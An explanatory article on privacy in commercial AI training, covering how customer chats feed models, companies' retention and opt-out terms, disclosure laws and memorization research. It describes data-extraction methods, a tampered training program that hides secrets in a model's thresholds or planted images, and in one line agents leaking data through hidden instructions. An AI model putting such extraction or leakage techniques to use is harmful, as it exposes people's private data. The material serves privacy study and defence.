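# Privacy and data safety in black-box neural network training for commercial products

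## How commercial products train on data, and in what sense they are black boxes

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting them until the outputs fit the examples better. Companies now sell networks that answer customers, summarize documents, flag suspicious payments and hold open-ended conversations. To train them, the companies need enormous numbers of examples, which they take from public web pages, licensed archives, business records and users' conversations with the products. Much of this material is about identifiable people.

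It is hard to establish what happens to those people's data after training, because nobody can look a person up in a trained network and companies publish little about what went into it. Keeping the data safe means three things. Confidentiality means that nobody gets the data without a right to them, whether by stealing a file or through the model's answers. Control means that the people or businesses the data came from can decide how a company uses the data and can have them deleted. Integrity means that training ran on the data and code its operators believe they used, and that nobody tampered with either. A product can have one of these without the others. For example, a company may keep a conversation confidential and still train on it against the customer's wishes.

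### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Most of these products are built on language models, which developers train to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that word was "right" and the model gave it a probability of 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6; at 50 percent, it is about 0.7.

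Gradient descent then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight moved slightly, and takes a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The procedure repeats this over trillions of words, usually averaging the loss over a batch of texts before each step. Each sentence slightly adjusts a great many weights at once instead of being stored as text. Its effect is mixed with those of the rest of its batch, and every later batch adjusts the weights again.

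### One support message and where it goes

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "This is Dana Whitlock. My parcel never came, please refund the card ending 4417." The shop answers through Fin, an automated support agent from the software company Intercom.

Much of the training for the model that reads Dana's message took place outside Intercom. Doyle writes in the Intercom help page *AI model training and fine-tuning* that the company's current models all start from open-weight models, which are networks whose weights another developer has published. That developer collected the original training data. For an example of what such collection involves, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and more than a billion images for Anthropic's own model Claude Opus 5. They come from public web archives, Anthropic's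 crawler, licensed and private datasets, acquired physical texts, machine-generated text, and chats that users allowed the company to use or attached to feedback.

Developers then clean the data. OpenAI describes excluding known aggregators of personal data, removing duplicates, and running a tool that detects and masks personal information in what is left. Pretraining follows, a long run of next-word prediction that produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller set of examples chosen for one job. The consultant who blogs as Ted points out in *Five things privacy experts know about AI* that the difference between the two stages matters for privacy, because a company can know which person each fine-tuning record came from, but nobody can know this for crawled web text.

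In the deployed product, Dana's message passes through a chain of models. Fin uses nine, including one that detects the language, one that summarizes the problem, two that find and rank relevant help articles, one that writes the reply and one that decides whether to call in a human. Answering her doesn't change the models' weights, though her message can affect them later if it is logged and used for training.

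Doyle writes that, for training, Intercom typically keeps the text of the conversation, attributes such as its date and the length of the answer, and the articles the system retrieved. According to Fin, the company removes identifying details with tools such as Microsoft's Presidio before building a training set. This step should remove Dana's name and card digits but keep her complaint. Doyle calls the result anonymized but adds that Intercom will still treat it as subject to the GDPR, the European privacy law, which does not apply to truly anonymous data. The shop can opt out of all this in its settings, which Dana cannot access.

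Intercom excludes conversations between customers and human staff from this training, but Airbnb trains on them. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 40 support agents and more than 5,000 cases. For each case the system drafted two replies, and the agent marked the better one, recorded whether to use it and why, scored the reference articles behind it and named any that were missing. Airbnb retrained its models on these annotations, and the update cycle shrank from three months to weeks. An automatic filter removed 14.3 percent of the training examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5 percent of those for the writing model, but it checked the quality of the annotations rather than looking for names or card numbers. Zhao and colleagues also found that mixing old annotations with new ones worked better than training on new ones alone, so an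 old message may be used again in every round of training.

In Meta's version of the loop, a single conversation can be used at several stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs users' conversations with the characters and screens them for safety and for high-risk identifiers. It then thins out near-duplicates and rebalances the rest, for instance by capping each character's share of the sample at 3 percent. Human annotators read some of the remaining conversations and rank possible replies. Meta uses those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. It trains other networks on what users did next, such as giving a thumbs-up or carrying on within ten minutes. Meta also generates new replies to the users' prompts, keeps the highest-scoring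 ones and fine-tunes the next chat model on the result.

A single chat can influence several networks, though the user talks to only one of them. The commercial benefit is clear, since seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch raised engagement, one of them by 19.4 percent on the company's measure of engagement depth. Nie and colleagues write that the privacy checks keep identifiable information out of annotation and training, but their short description gives no error rate.

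Training practices vary by company and product. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that six leading US developers all appear to train on users' chats by default, though OpenAI exempts its business products unless the customer opts in.

### What a database can do that a network cannot

If Dana's message had gone only into a database, it would be stored as a row with an identifier. An employee could search for it, and the system could log who opened it. A delete command would remove it, copies in backups would eventually be deleted too, and a second search would confirm that it was gone. Fin keeps the shop's help articles in roughly this kind of store. When the shop edits an article, Intercom updates the stored copy that the system looks up before answering.

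The weights allow none of these operations because they contain no row for Dana to search, log access to or delete separately. OpenAI promotes this by calling its models "learning machines, not databases", which keep no copies of what they trained on. That is a fair description of the file format, but it goes too far as an assurance. Ted disputes the assurance outright because models do retain near-exact copies of some examples, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

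This contrast shows in what companies promise customers who opt out. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* describe a policy, in effect since August 17, 2026, of using data from its workplace software, including its support-ticket product, to improve that software for all customers. If a customer opts out, Atlassian promises to remove the content its users wrote from its datasets within 30 days and the metadata within 90. It has no equivalent way to delete the data from models already trained on it, so it promises to retrain them, but gives no date. Intercom's commitment is narrower. Doyle writes that after an opt-out, the company will not use the customer's data to create *further* training data, which leaves existing models unchanged.

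### Several meanings of "black box"

People call these systems black boxes for largely unrelated reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of these reasons in *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article about systems that sort and rank people or content, such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines.

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, told VentureBeat that it was "very transparent" about having built its main answering model on an open-weight one, but declined to say which. Formal disclosures can be nearly as vague. The European form that Anthropic filled in for Claude Opus 5 has a field for the most relevant domain names it crawled, but Anthropic entered types of website, such as math sites and document-sharing sites, and domain endings such as .com, .org and .net. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant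 to California Civil Code Section 3111* also lists broad types of source and puts the size of its datasets in the trillions of tokens.

Burrell's next form of opacity is technical illiteracy. Dana could have Intercom's complete training code and still not understand it, because reading code takes skills that most people lack. The last form, technical opacity, comes from the nature and scale of machine learning, and it affects developers too. Intercom's engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to say how Dana's message changed them. A law can compel a secretive company to publish its code, and an expert can read that code for a layperson, but neither remedy resolves technical opacity.

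Security researchers also use the phrase to describe a kind of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. With black-box access, a person can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activity inside the network as it runs, and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each word. In this sense, whether a model is a black box depends on the access a person has, so the same model is a black box to Dana and a white box to Intercom. White-box access does not remove technical opacity, because the person still has to interpret billions of numbers.

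Withholding the weights protects data to some extent. *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta, 2019) shows how tampering with the training program can leak confidential data through a decision tree, a simpler model that compares measurements with thresholds. The tampered program encrypts the training data, converts them into digits and hides the digits in the last decimal places of the thresholds, so that 0.323750 becomes 0.329833. These small changes hardly affect the tree's decisions, but anyone who has the model and knows the method can recover the data. Someone with only black-box access cannot read the thresholds, but the tampered program can also add artificial images to the training set, with labels that encode the secret data bit by bit. An outsider can then recover the data by submitting those images and noting the answers.

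Researchers disagree about how much access outside examiners should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum because the answers come from the system under audit and the queries are easy to repeat. It also warns that overly broad access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, since examiners cannot try every possible input and their results depend on which ones they think of. They suggest letting examiners run any analysis on the model's weights without letting them copy the weights.

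Even white-box access may not give Dana what she needs, because it typically does not include the training data. The most direct evidence of whether a company used her message is in its datasets and training records. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box".

| | Outputs | Weights | Training data and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (Dana) | Her own chats | No | Privacy policies and public summaries |
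| Business customer (the shop) | Its customers' chats with Fin | No | Its own logs, Intercom's certificates and outside test reports; not the training set |
| Regulator | Whatever it can query | Only by legal power or agreement | Public summaries, and more where the law lets it demand more |
| Developer (Intercom) | Yes | Yes | Its own fine-tuning data; usually not the data behind a base model from another company |

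A product's developer may not know everything its model was trained on. Intercom can account for the support conversations it selected, stripped of personal details and used for training. But if Dana's name and old address were also on a web page crawled years earlier for the base model, Intercom most likely has no record of it, because it has the base model's weights but probably not a list of the training data.

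## What companies disclose about their use of customer data

A company can expose a customer's message even if no model has memorized it. Memorization is the encoding of a particular training example in a model's weights so that someone can recover it. Suppose Dana Whitlock pastes her complaint about an overdue refund into a chatbot on her personal account and asks for a firmer version. The chatbot company now stores a copy that includes her name and card digits. Staff may read that copy, a court may demand it, or somebody may leave the server open to the internet. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classify privacy incidents partly by the language model's role, and they describe the model as "not directly involved" in leaks of stored chats.

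Dana's safety then depends on how the company handles the copy, and she knows little about that beyond what the company tells her. Corporate opacity (a company's non-disclosure of its data, training methods or data handling) is therefore a risk in itself. She can't object to a use she has never heard of, and she probably won't find out if the company breaks a promise.

### Consumer terms in late 2026

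OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI still train on chats from personal accounts by default, and all four offer a setting that turns this off. Paying for a subscription doesn't change the default. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for the free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans. Google turns on the equivalent setting, Keep Activity, for every adult who uses its Gemini chatbot. People who use xAI's chatbot, Grok, without logging in can't opt out in some regions outside the EU and the UK (xAI, 2025).

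The table lists the main terms for personal accounts. Anthropic's retention periods come from its *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's come from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The figure for OpenAI is the standard deletion time that Mireshghallah and Li report.

| | Training on chats | How long the company keeps chats | If the user clicks a feedback button |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
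| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged for misuse | Keeps the data for 5 years and may train on them |
| Google | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to 3 years after human review | Collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats, even after an opt-out, and keeps reviewed material for up to 3 years |
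| xAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | May train on the feedback, even after an opt-out |

If a user named Dana has opted out of training at OpenAI but clicks the thumbs-down because a draft misspelled her name, the company may still train on the entire conversation. When she gives feedback to Google, it also collects uploaded files and material from connected apps if her recent chats contain any. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it. This offers some protection, but it doesn't remove the name Dana typed into the chat.

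Opting out covers less than a user might assume. OpenAI promises not to train on *new* conversations. Anthropic also stops using older stored chats in future training, but according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the data remain in finished models and in training runs already under way. Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may train its safety systems on chats that those systems have flagged.

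Google users who opt out by turning off Keep Activity can't connect Gemini to Gmail, Calendar or Google Docs. Human reviewers may still look at their chats to protect Google and its users, and Google may use the chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so the reviewers can't see the account. Google says it doesn't delete the reviewed copies when the user deletes their history because the copies are no longer connected to the account.

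### Anthropic's move to opt-out

Companies can change their terms without any action by the user. Until 2025, Anthropic promised not to train on consumers' chats unless its safety systems had flagged them, the user had reported them, or the user had opted in. In late August 2025, it changed the default to allow training unless the user opted out. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks revisions to online terms.

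Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as "giving users the choice" of whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had to choose by October 8, 2025 (originally September 28) to keep using the service. But users who had relied on the earlier promise not to train on their chats now had to act to keep that protection. For those who allowed training, retention rose from 30 days to five years, but only for chats started or resumed after the change.

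Little of this has changed since. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists revisions in January and July 2026 that deal with health data, connected apps, identity checks and research studies, but do not change the training default or the five-year period. Mireshghallah and Li's figure of ten years for Anthropic's storage of feedback is out of date, and the current period is five years.

Firms outside the chatbot business make such changes too. Duong (2026) notes in *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally* that Starlink revised its privacy policy in January 2026 so that it could use its satellite internet customers' personal information to train AI models.

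### Business accounts

Companies that buy AI services get better terms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't train general models on business customers' content without permission. xAI, which became SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) after SpaceX took it over, doesn't either, although SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* say it sometimes offers free credits to customers who let it train on their data.

The business gives that permission, though. Under its contracts for workplace accounts, Anthropic treats the customer organization as the "controller", which decides how data may be used, and itself as a "processor", which follows instructions. If a shop agrees to share its data for training, it makes that decision for Dana too. The terms also depend on the type of account. An employee who pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account puts the list under consumer terms, even if the employer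 pays for a business plan.

A company that promises not to train on customer data may still store it. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable new models and required at least 30 days of storage, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, law firms and health providers found the rule hard to accept.

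Anthropic partly gave way in September. It announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer, and it allowed eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days as the default minimum retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and lets the company withdraw the exception. The retained data serve a safety purpose, but keeping confidential material for 30 days also gives others a chance to steal or subpoena it.

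### Deleted chats in court, and private chats in public

Courts can override a company's retention policy. On May 13, 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Almost none of the users affected were involved in the lawsuit. For months OpenAI had to keep chats that consumers had deleted, whatever their settings. The order also covered business customers who used its programming interface without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

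Mireshghallah and Li wrote that OpenAI's consumers could not delete their data. That was accurate under the order, but on October 9, 2025, the judge approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of September 26. The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving data from some accounts that the publishers had identified. Separately, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Chats that users never deleted could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit that does not involve them.

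Other chats have become public. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 Grok conversations exposed through public links. Grok's share button creates a web address for the conversation, and xAI warns in its FAQ that search engines may index the page if the user posts the link publicly. Many people who press "share" presumably mean to show the chat to one friend. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek accessible on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text.

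### Have researchers studied the wrong risk?

Mireshghallah and Li think that privacy researchers have paid far too little attention to events like these. They distinguish five kinds of incident:

- A model reproduces personal data from its training set.
- Stored chats reach outsiders, or the company uses them under a consent that users did not understand.
- A model acting as an agent passes on private material it has access to, for example because an attacker hid instructions in a document it reads.
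- A model infers something personal from harmless-looking input, such as a location from a photograph.
- A model gathers scattered public facts about someone. In the authors' example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment on a web page, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

They then classified 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security between 2016 and 2025. Ninety-two percent dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection of chats, and less than 8 percent dealt with the last three kinds of incident combined.

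The 92 percent is easy to misread because it combines two different subjects. Cryptographic protection addresses stored and transmitted chats, which is part of what Mireshghallah and Li want researchers to care about, but it does nothing about misleading consent. The choice of conferences also affects the figure, since work on privacy policies often appears elsewhere. King and colleagues, for example, presented their study at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Most importantly, a count of papers measures attention, not which incidents hurt the most people. Mireshghallah and Li support that part of their case with examples rather than a measured comparison.

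The Grok exposure came from links and the DeepSeek exposure from a server, and neither required anyone to extract data from a model's weights. For someone deciding whether to paste a medical letter into a chatbot, storage and sharing are probably more immediate worries than extraction.

But memorization is probably more common than the known incidents suggest. A researcher can find an open database and the company can close it, but a stranger who gets someone's old address from a model may think the model made it up and not report it. Removing one person's data from a trained network is also difficult, and once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

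The two risks also reinforce each other. When a company trains on chats by default, its models might later reproduce stored conversations, and Mireshghallah and Li list user interactions among the data at risk of reproduction. Their survey strongly supports more work on agents, inference and consent, but offers much weaker support for doing less work on memorization.

### What disclosure laws require

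The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the summary, which Anthropic filled in for Claude Opus 5. Developers must describe their types of sources and state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other services. For crawled material, the template calls for the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content taken, with a lower threshold for small companies.

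OpenAI published its training-data summary under California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the data were collected and whether they contain personal information.

These summaries describe whole collections of data, so they don't show Dana whether a particular record was included. Suppose her old address was on a small hobby forum. If the forum is missing from the list of top domains, it may still be among the 90 percent of domains that the list omits. If it is listed, she learns that the developer crawled the site, but not whether her page was kept after filtering. A statement that the data include personal information doesn't show whether any of it is hers.

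Dana can learn a little more about her chatbot conversation. If the company discloses that it trains on chats and she left the setting on, her conversation was eligible, but the company may not have selected it, since developers discard much of what they collect. A statement that the company used no customer conversations at all would tell her more, because it covers hers too and gives a regulator a definite claim to investigate. Checking such a claim technically, without relying on the company's records, is a separate problem.

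Voluntary disclosure is patchy. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored 14. One question concerned the five largest sources of data from a developer's own products used in building its model. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for it. The answer, taken from a privacy policy, lists data a user might provide, such as files, images and voice, and what xAI may do with them. It does not identify which of these were used to build Grok.

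Companies usually defend such gaps by citing trade secrets. The choice and mixture of data strongly affect how good a model is, so a detailed inventory would help competitors copy it. xAI made this argument when it sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, claiming the law would force it to give up valuable secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law. European legislators had already accepted part of the argument, and the AI Act requires summaries that are broad in scope rather than technically detailed.

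Trade secrecy is a reasonable argument for withholding a full list of sources and their proportions. A detailed list can also expose a developer to copyright claims, which is a reason to withhold it that has little to do with protecting know-how. But trade secrecy hardly explains why a company couldn't tell Dana privately whether it had used her conversation, since that answer would reveal almost nothing about how it trained the model. To answer her, however, the company would need records linking each training example to the person it came from, and the usual practice of stripping identifiers before training removes that link.

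## Memorization: what a trained network keeps of its data

Once a company has removed the link between Dana and her training example, it can't look up whether it trained on her message. The weights may still hold part of the message, but this counts as memorization only if someone can recover information specific to that message.

A model trained on a million support messages will probably complete "please refund the card ending" with four digits. This is generalization, because many messages share the pattern. If a customer named Dana wrote one of those messages about a card ending in 4417, and the model completes her name and complaint with 4417, it has probably memorized something that only her message could have supplied, because a random guess would be right one time in 10,000.

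We often can't tell from the output alone whether a model memorized its training data or generalized from it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains a request for 2 to the power of 100, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that later gives the same answer may have memorized it or calculated it.

Memorization also differs from overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting is measured as an average over a whole dataset, so a model that shows little of it can still have memorized a single example, such as somebody's card number.

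### The Secret Sharer

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) made memorization measurable in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network to predict the next character. They stopped training when the network was best at predicting text it had not seen. When they typed the sentence up to "078-", the network filled in the remaining digits.

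To put a number on the effect, Carlini and colleagues planted canaries, which are artificial records with a randomly chosen secret. After training, they sorted every value the secret could have had by the probability the model gave it. The secret's position in that list is its rank, and its exposure is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion nine-digit strings, and the model ranked this one first, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it would have been 19.9. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, and for the last four digits of a card it is only 13.3. An exposure of 13 would therefore put Dana's digits at or near the top of the ranking, while a nine-digit number with the same exposure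 would rank about 120,000th.

An ordinary user may never see a secret, even one with a high rank. After "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. To extract the canary, Carlini and colleagues needed a search that followed the most probable partial strings. It found a nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

They also showed that overfitting was not the cause. When they deliberately trained a network for too long, exposure peaked at the tenth epoch (one pass through the data), when the error on unseen text was lowest, and did not rise afterwards. They could still extract the canary after compressing the network's 600,000 weights to one byte each, which made the network much smaller than even a compressed copy of the training text, so it had not simply stored everything.

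The group then looked for secrets they had not planted. They trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers.

Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, memorized much less. Its model was trained on billions of word sequences from the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in the data between one and 10,000 times. The phrases planted least often had negligible exposure. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in the most likely thousandth of the candidates, and the search could not recover it. They suggest that developers use such results to decide how far to limit unique phrases and how much noise to add during training.

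### Testing for real training text

Measuring exposure requires a list of candidates, which exists for card numbers but not for a paragraph of somebody's medical history. For ordinary text, researchers usually measure discoverable extraction. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data and have it continue by choosing the most likely token at each step. If the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable. These lengths are a convention, and some researchers use 32. Dana's message is shorter than the usual prefix, so the standard test can't be run on it by itself.

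The test also misses some memorized text because it makes only one attempt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage on which a model with 12 billion weights got the first 36 tokens of the continuation right. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so the model produced a different one and diverged from the original, and the test recorded a failure. But commercial chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and with one common method of doing this, the model had a 16.2 percent probability of producing the full passage.

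Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an attacker would need. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To succeed at least once with probability *p*, the attacker needs:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 16.2 percent, four attempts give a better than even chance of success, and 14 give a 90 percent chance. If *q* is 0.1 percent, an even chance takes 693 attempts, which a program can easily make. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q* without these attempts by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. An attacker also has to recognize the right answer, but card and phone numbers are easy to check elsewhere.

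Counterfactual memorization comes closest to the definition. It compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. The version for labels comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*:

memorization of example *i* = Pr[correct label for *i*, trained with *i*] − Pr[correct label for *i*, trained without *i*]

If classifiers trained on an odd photograph label it correctly 95 percent of the time, and classifiers trained without it do so 10 percent of the time, its memorization score is 0.85. For language models, researchers compare how well the two sets of models predict the text. A good estimate can take hundreds of trained models, which is too expensive for a large commercial system. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only two. It splits the data in half, trains a model on each half, and measures how much more probability the first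 model gives to a record from its own half than the second does.

### A famous poem and a correct guess

These measures can give very different results for the same text. If a famous poem appears on thousands of web pages, a model that recites it has clearly memorized it by the discoverable extraction test. Yet the counterfactual score of each page is close to zero, because the model could still learn the poem's wording from the other pages if that one were removed.

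With a poem, this is more a copyright issue than a privacy issue, but the same thing happens with a home address that dozens of people-search sites have copied. Every copy would get a low counterfactual score, yet the model could still reproduce the address. To measure memorization meaningfully, a tester would have to remove from the training data every copy at once, or everything about that person.

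Suppose someone prompts a model for the work email of a man who appears nowhere in its training data. The model produces the correct address by combining his first and last names in the format it learned for his employer. His counterfactual score is zero because there was no record to remove, so this is generalization, even if he feels just as exposed. Mireshghallah and Li would count it as inference.

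Such guesses can also inflate extraction rates. Morris and colleagues checked for this by running the same extraction test on text kept out of training. With a large training set free of duplicates, the success rate on training text fell to almost exactly the rate on the unseen text, so on average the apparent extractions were good guesses.

Their own measure makes this kind of comparison, using a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. It counts the memorized bits in a text as log₂ of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the text to the reference's, or as zero if the reference's probability is at least as high. A reference that predicts the poem and the email convention well removes both from the count. It would also remove the copied home address if its training data included it, so what counts as memorized depends partly on the choice of reference.

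### What raises memorization

Repetition greatly increases memorization. Carlini and colleagues planted a canary in a translation model's 100,000 sentence pairs. One copy made the canary about a thousand times more likely than chance, and four copies were enough for the model to memorize it completely. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work on language models as linking verbatim recovery to repetition, model size and prompt length. Unlike the other two factors, prompt length doesn't affect the weights. A longer prompt only helps a tester find what the model has already memorized, so a failed test with a short prompt is weak evidence that the model has kept nothing.

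How much personal information a language model leaks also depends on its design. Most language models generate text from left to right, but diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) prompted both kinds with the openings of the same texts containing personal information, and the diffusion models leaked substantially less of it.

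Memorization starts early in training. In one of Carlini and colleagues' runs, a canary was already eight times more likely than chance after one epoch. Its exposure jumped whenever the network trained on the batch that contained it, then drifted, and sometimes fell, until that batch came up again. Training settings also mattered a lot, since some versions of a model with about the same accuracy differed greatly in how strongly they had memorized the same canary. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce memorization with almost no loss of accuracy, but can only tell by measuring it.

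### Does accuracy require it?

It would be convenient if memorization were just a flaw of current training methods. Feldman argues that for some tasks it isn't, and that the most accurate possible learner would memorize too. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to examples, and it has four premises:

1. Real data fall into many small groups, most of them rare. Pictures of birds, for instance, cover many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings.
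2. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each group is.
3. It often can't label a group correctly until it has seen a member, and one example then helps with the rest of the group.
4. From a single example, it can't tell an "atypical" group, which makes up roughly one in *n* cases when there are *n* training examples, from an "outlier" that is far rarer and will probably never come up again.

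An example that appears only once in the training data may be an outlier or may come from a rare group. A learner that ignores such examples loses no accuracy on the outliers, but it gets the rare groups wrong, and in long-tailed data these groups together make up a sizable share of future cases. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds of example, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both.

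Feldman considers a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten labels, the best achievable error is about 15 percent, and failing to fit these single examples adds around 7 percentage points. In another of his calculations, limiting memorization lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points for a smaller group with 10,000.

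Some experiments support this theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized images from standard datasets made the resulting models significantly less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts that study as further confirmation but adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), another survey, points out that some memorized examples have no significant effect on any test case.

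For privacy, the biggest limit of Feldman's theorem is that it covers labels, not the contents of examples. A classifier may need to remember that one strangely worded message was a refund request, but it doesn't need the card number for that. Feldman cites follow-up work, which he co-wrote, showing that for some kinds of data a learner has to memorize information about whole examples to be accurate. But Dana's card digits are an extreme outlier, because no other customer's message depends on them. The argument helps explain why methods tuned for accuracy would store such digits anyway, but it doesn't show that a support product needs them.

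### How much fits in the weights

A network can memorize only a limited amount of data. To find the limit, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any prediction better than chance must come from memory. They enlarged the dataset until the total amount memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

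If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about seven terabytes. If its capacity were spread evenly, it would have about 0.002 bits per token, which would seem too little to put anyone's data at risk.

But a nine-digit number takes only 29.9 bits, so the same 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than 900 million of them if the model stored nothing else. Models also don't spread their capacity evenly. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million weights on more deduplicated English text than it could hold, then looked at what it had memorized most. Seventeen of the top twenty passages contained stray text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Unusual names and identifiers are also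 rare strings, so an average per token is a poor guide to how much a model has memorized about the people who have them.

The 3.6 figure is not universal either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight.

### Fine-tuning on small private datasets

Smart Compose was trained on billions of sequences, which diluted the influence of any one email. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records may have only a few thousand, and it often trains on them several times. Airbnb also repeats data by reusing old annotations in each new round.

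Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied fine-tuning on student essays with real names and contact details, invented job applications, and medical cases tagged with made-up patient identifiers. Smaller datasets, higher learning rates (the size of each training step) and longer training led to more memorization. Stopping when the error on held-out data was lowest, as is usually advised, prevented much of the memorization. With further training, memorization kept increasing until about ten times as many epochs. Bigger models consistently memorized more only if training continued past the recommended stopping point.

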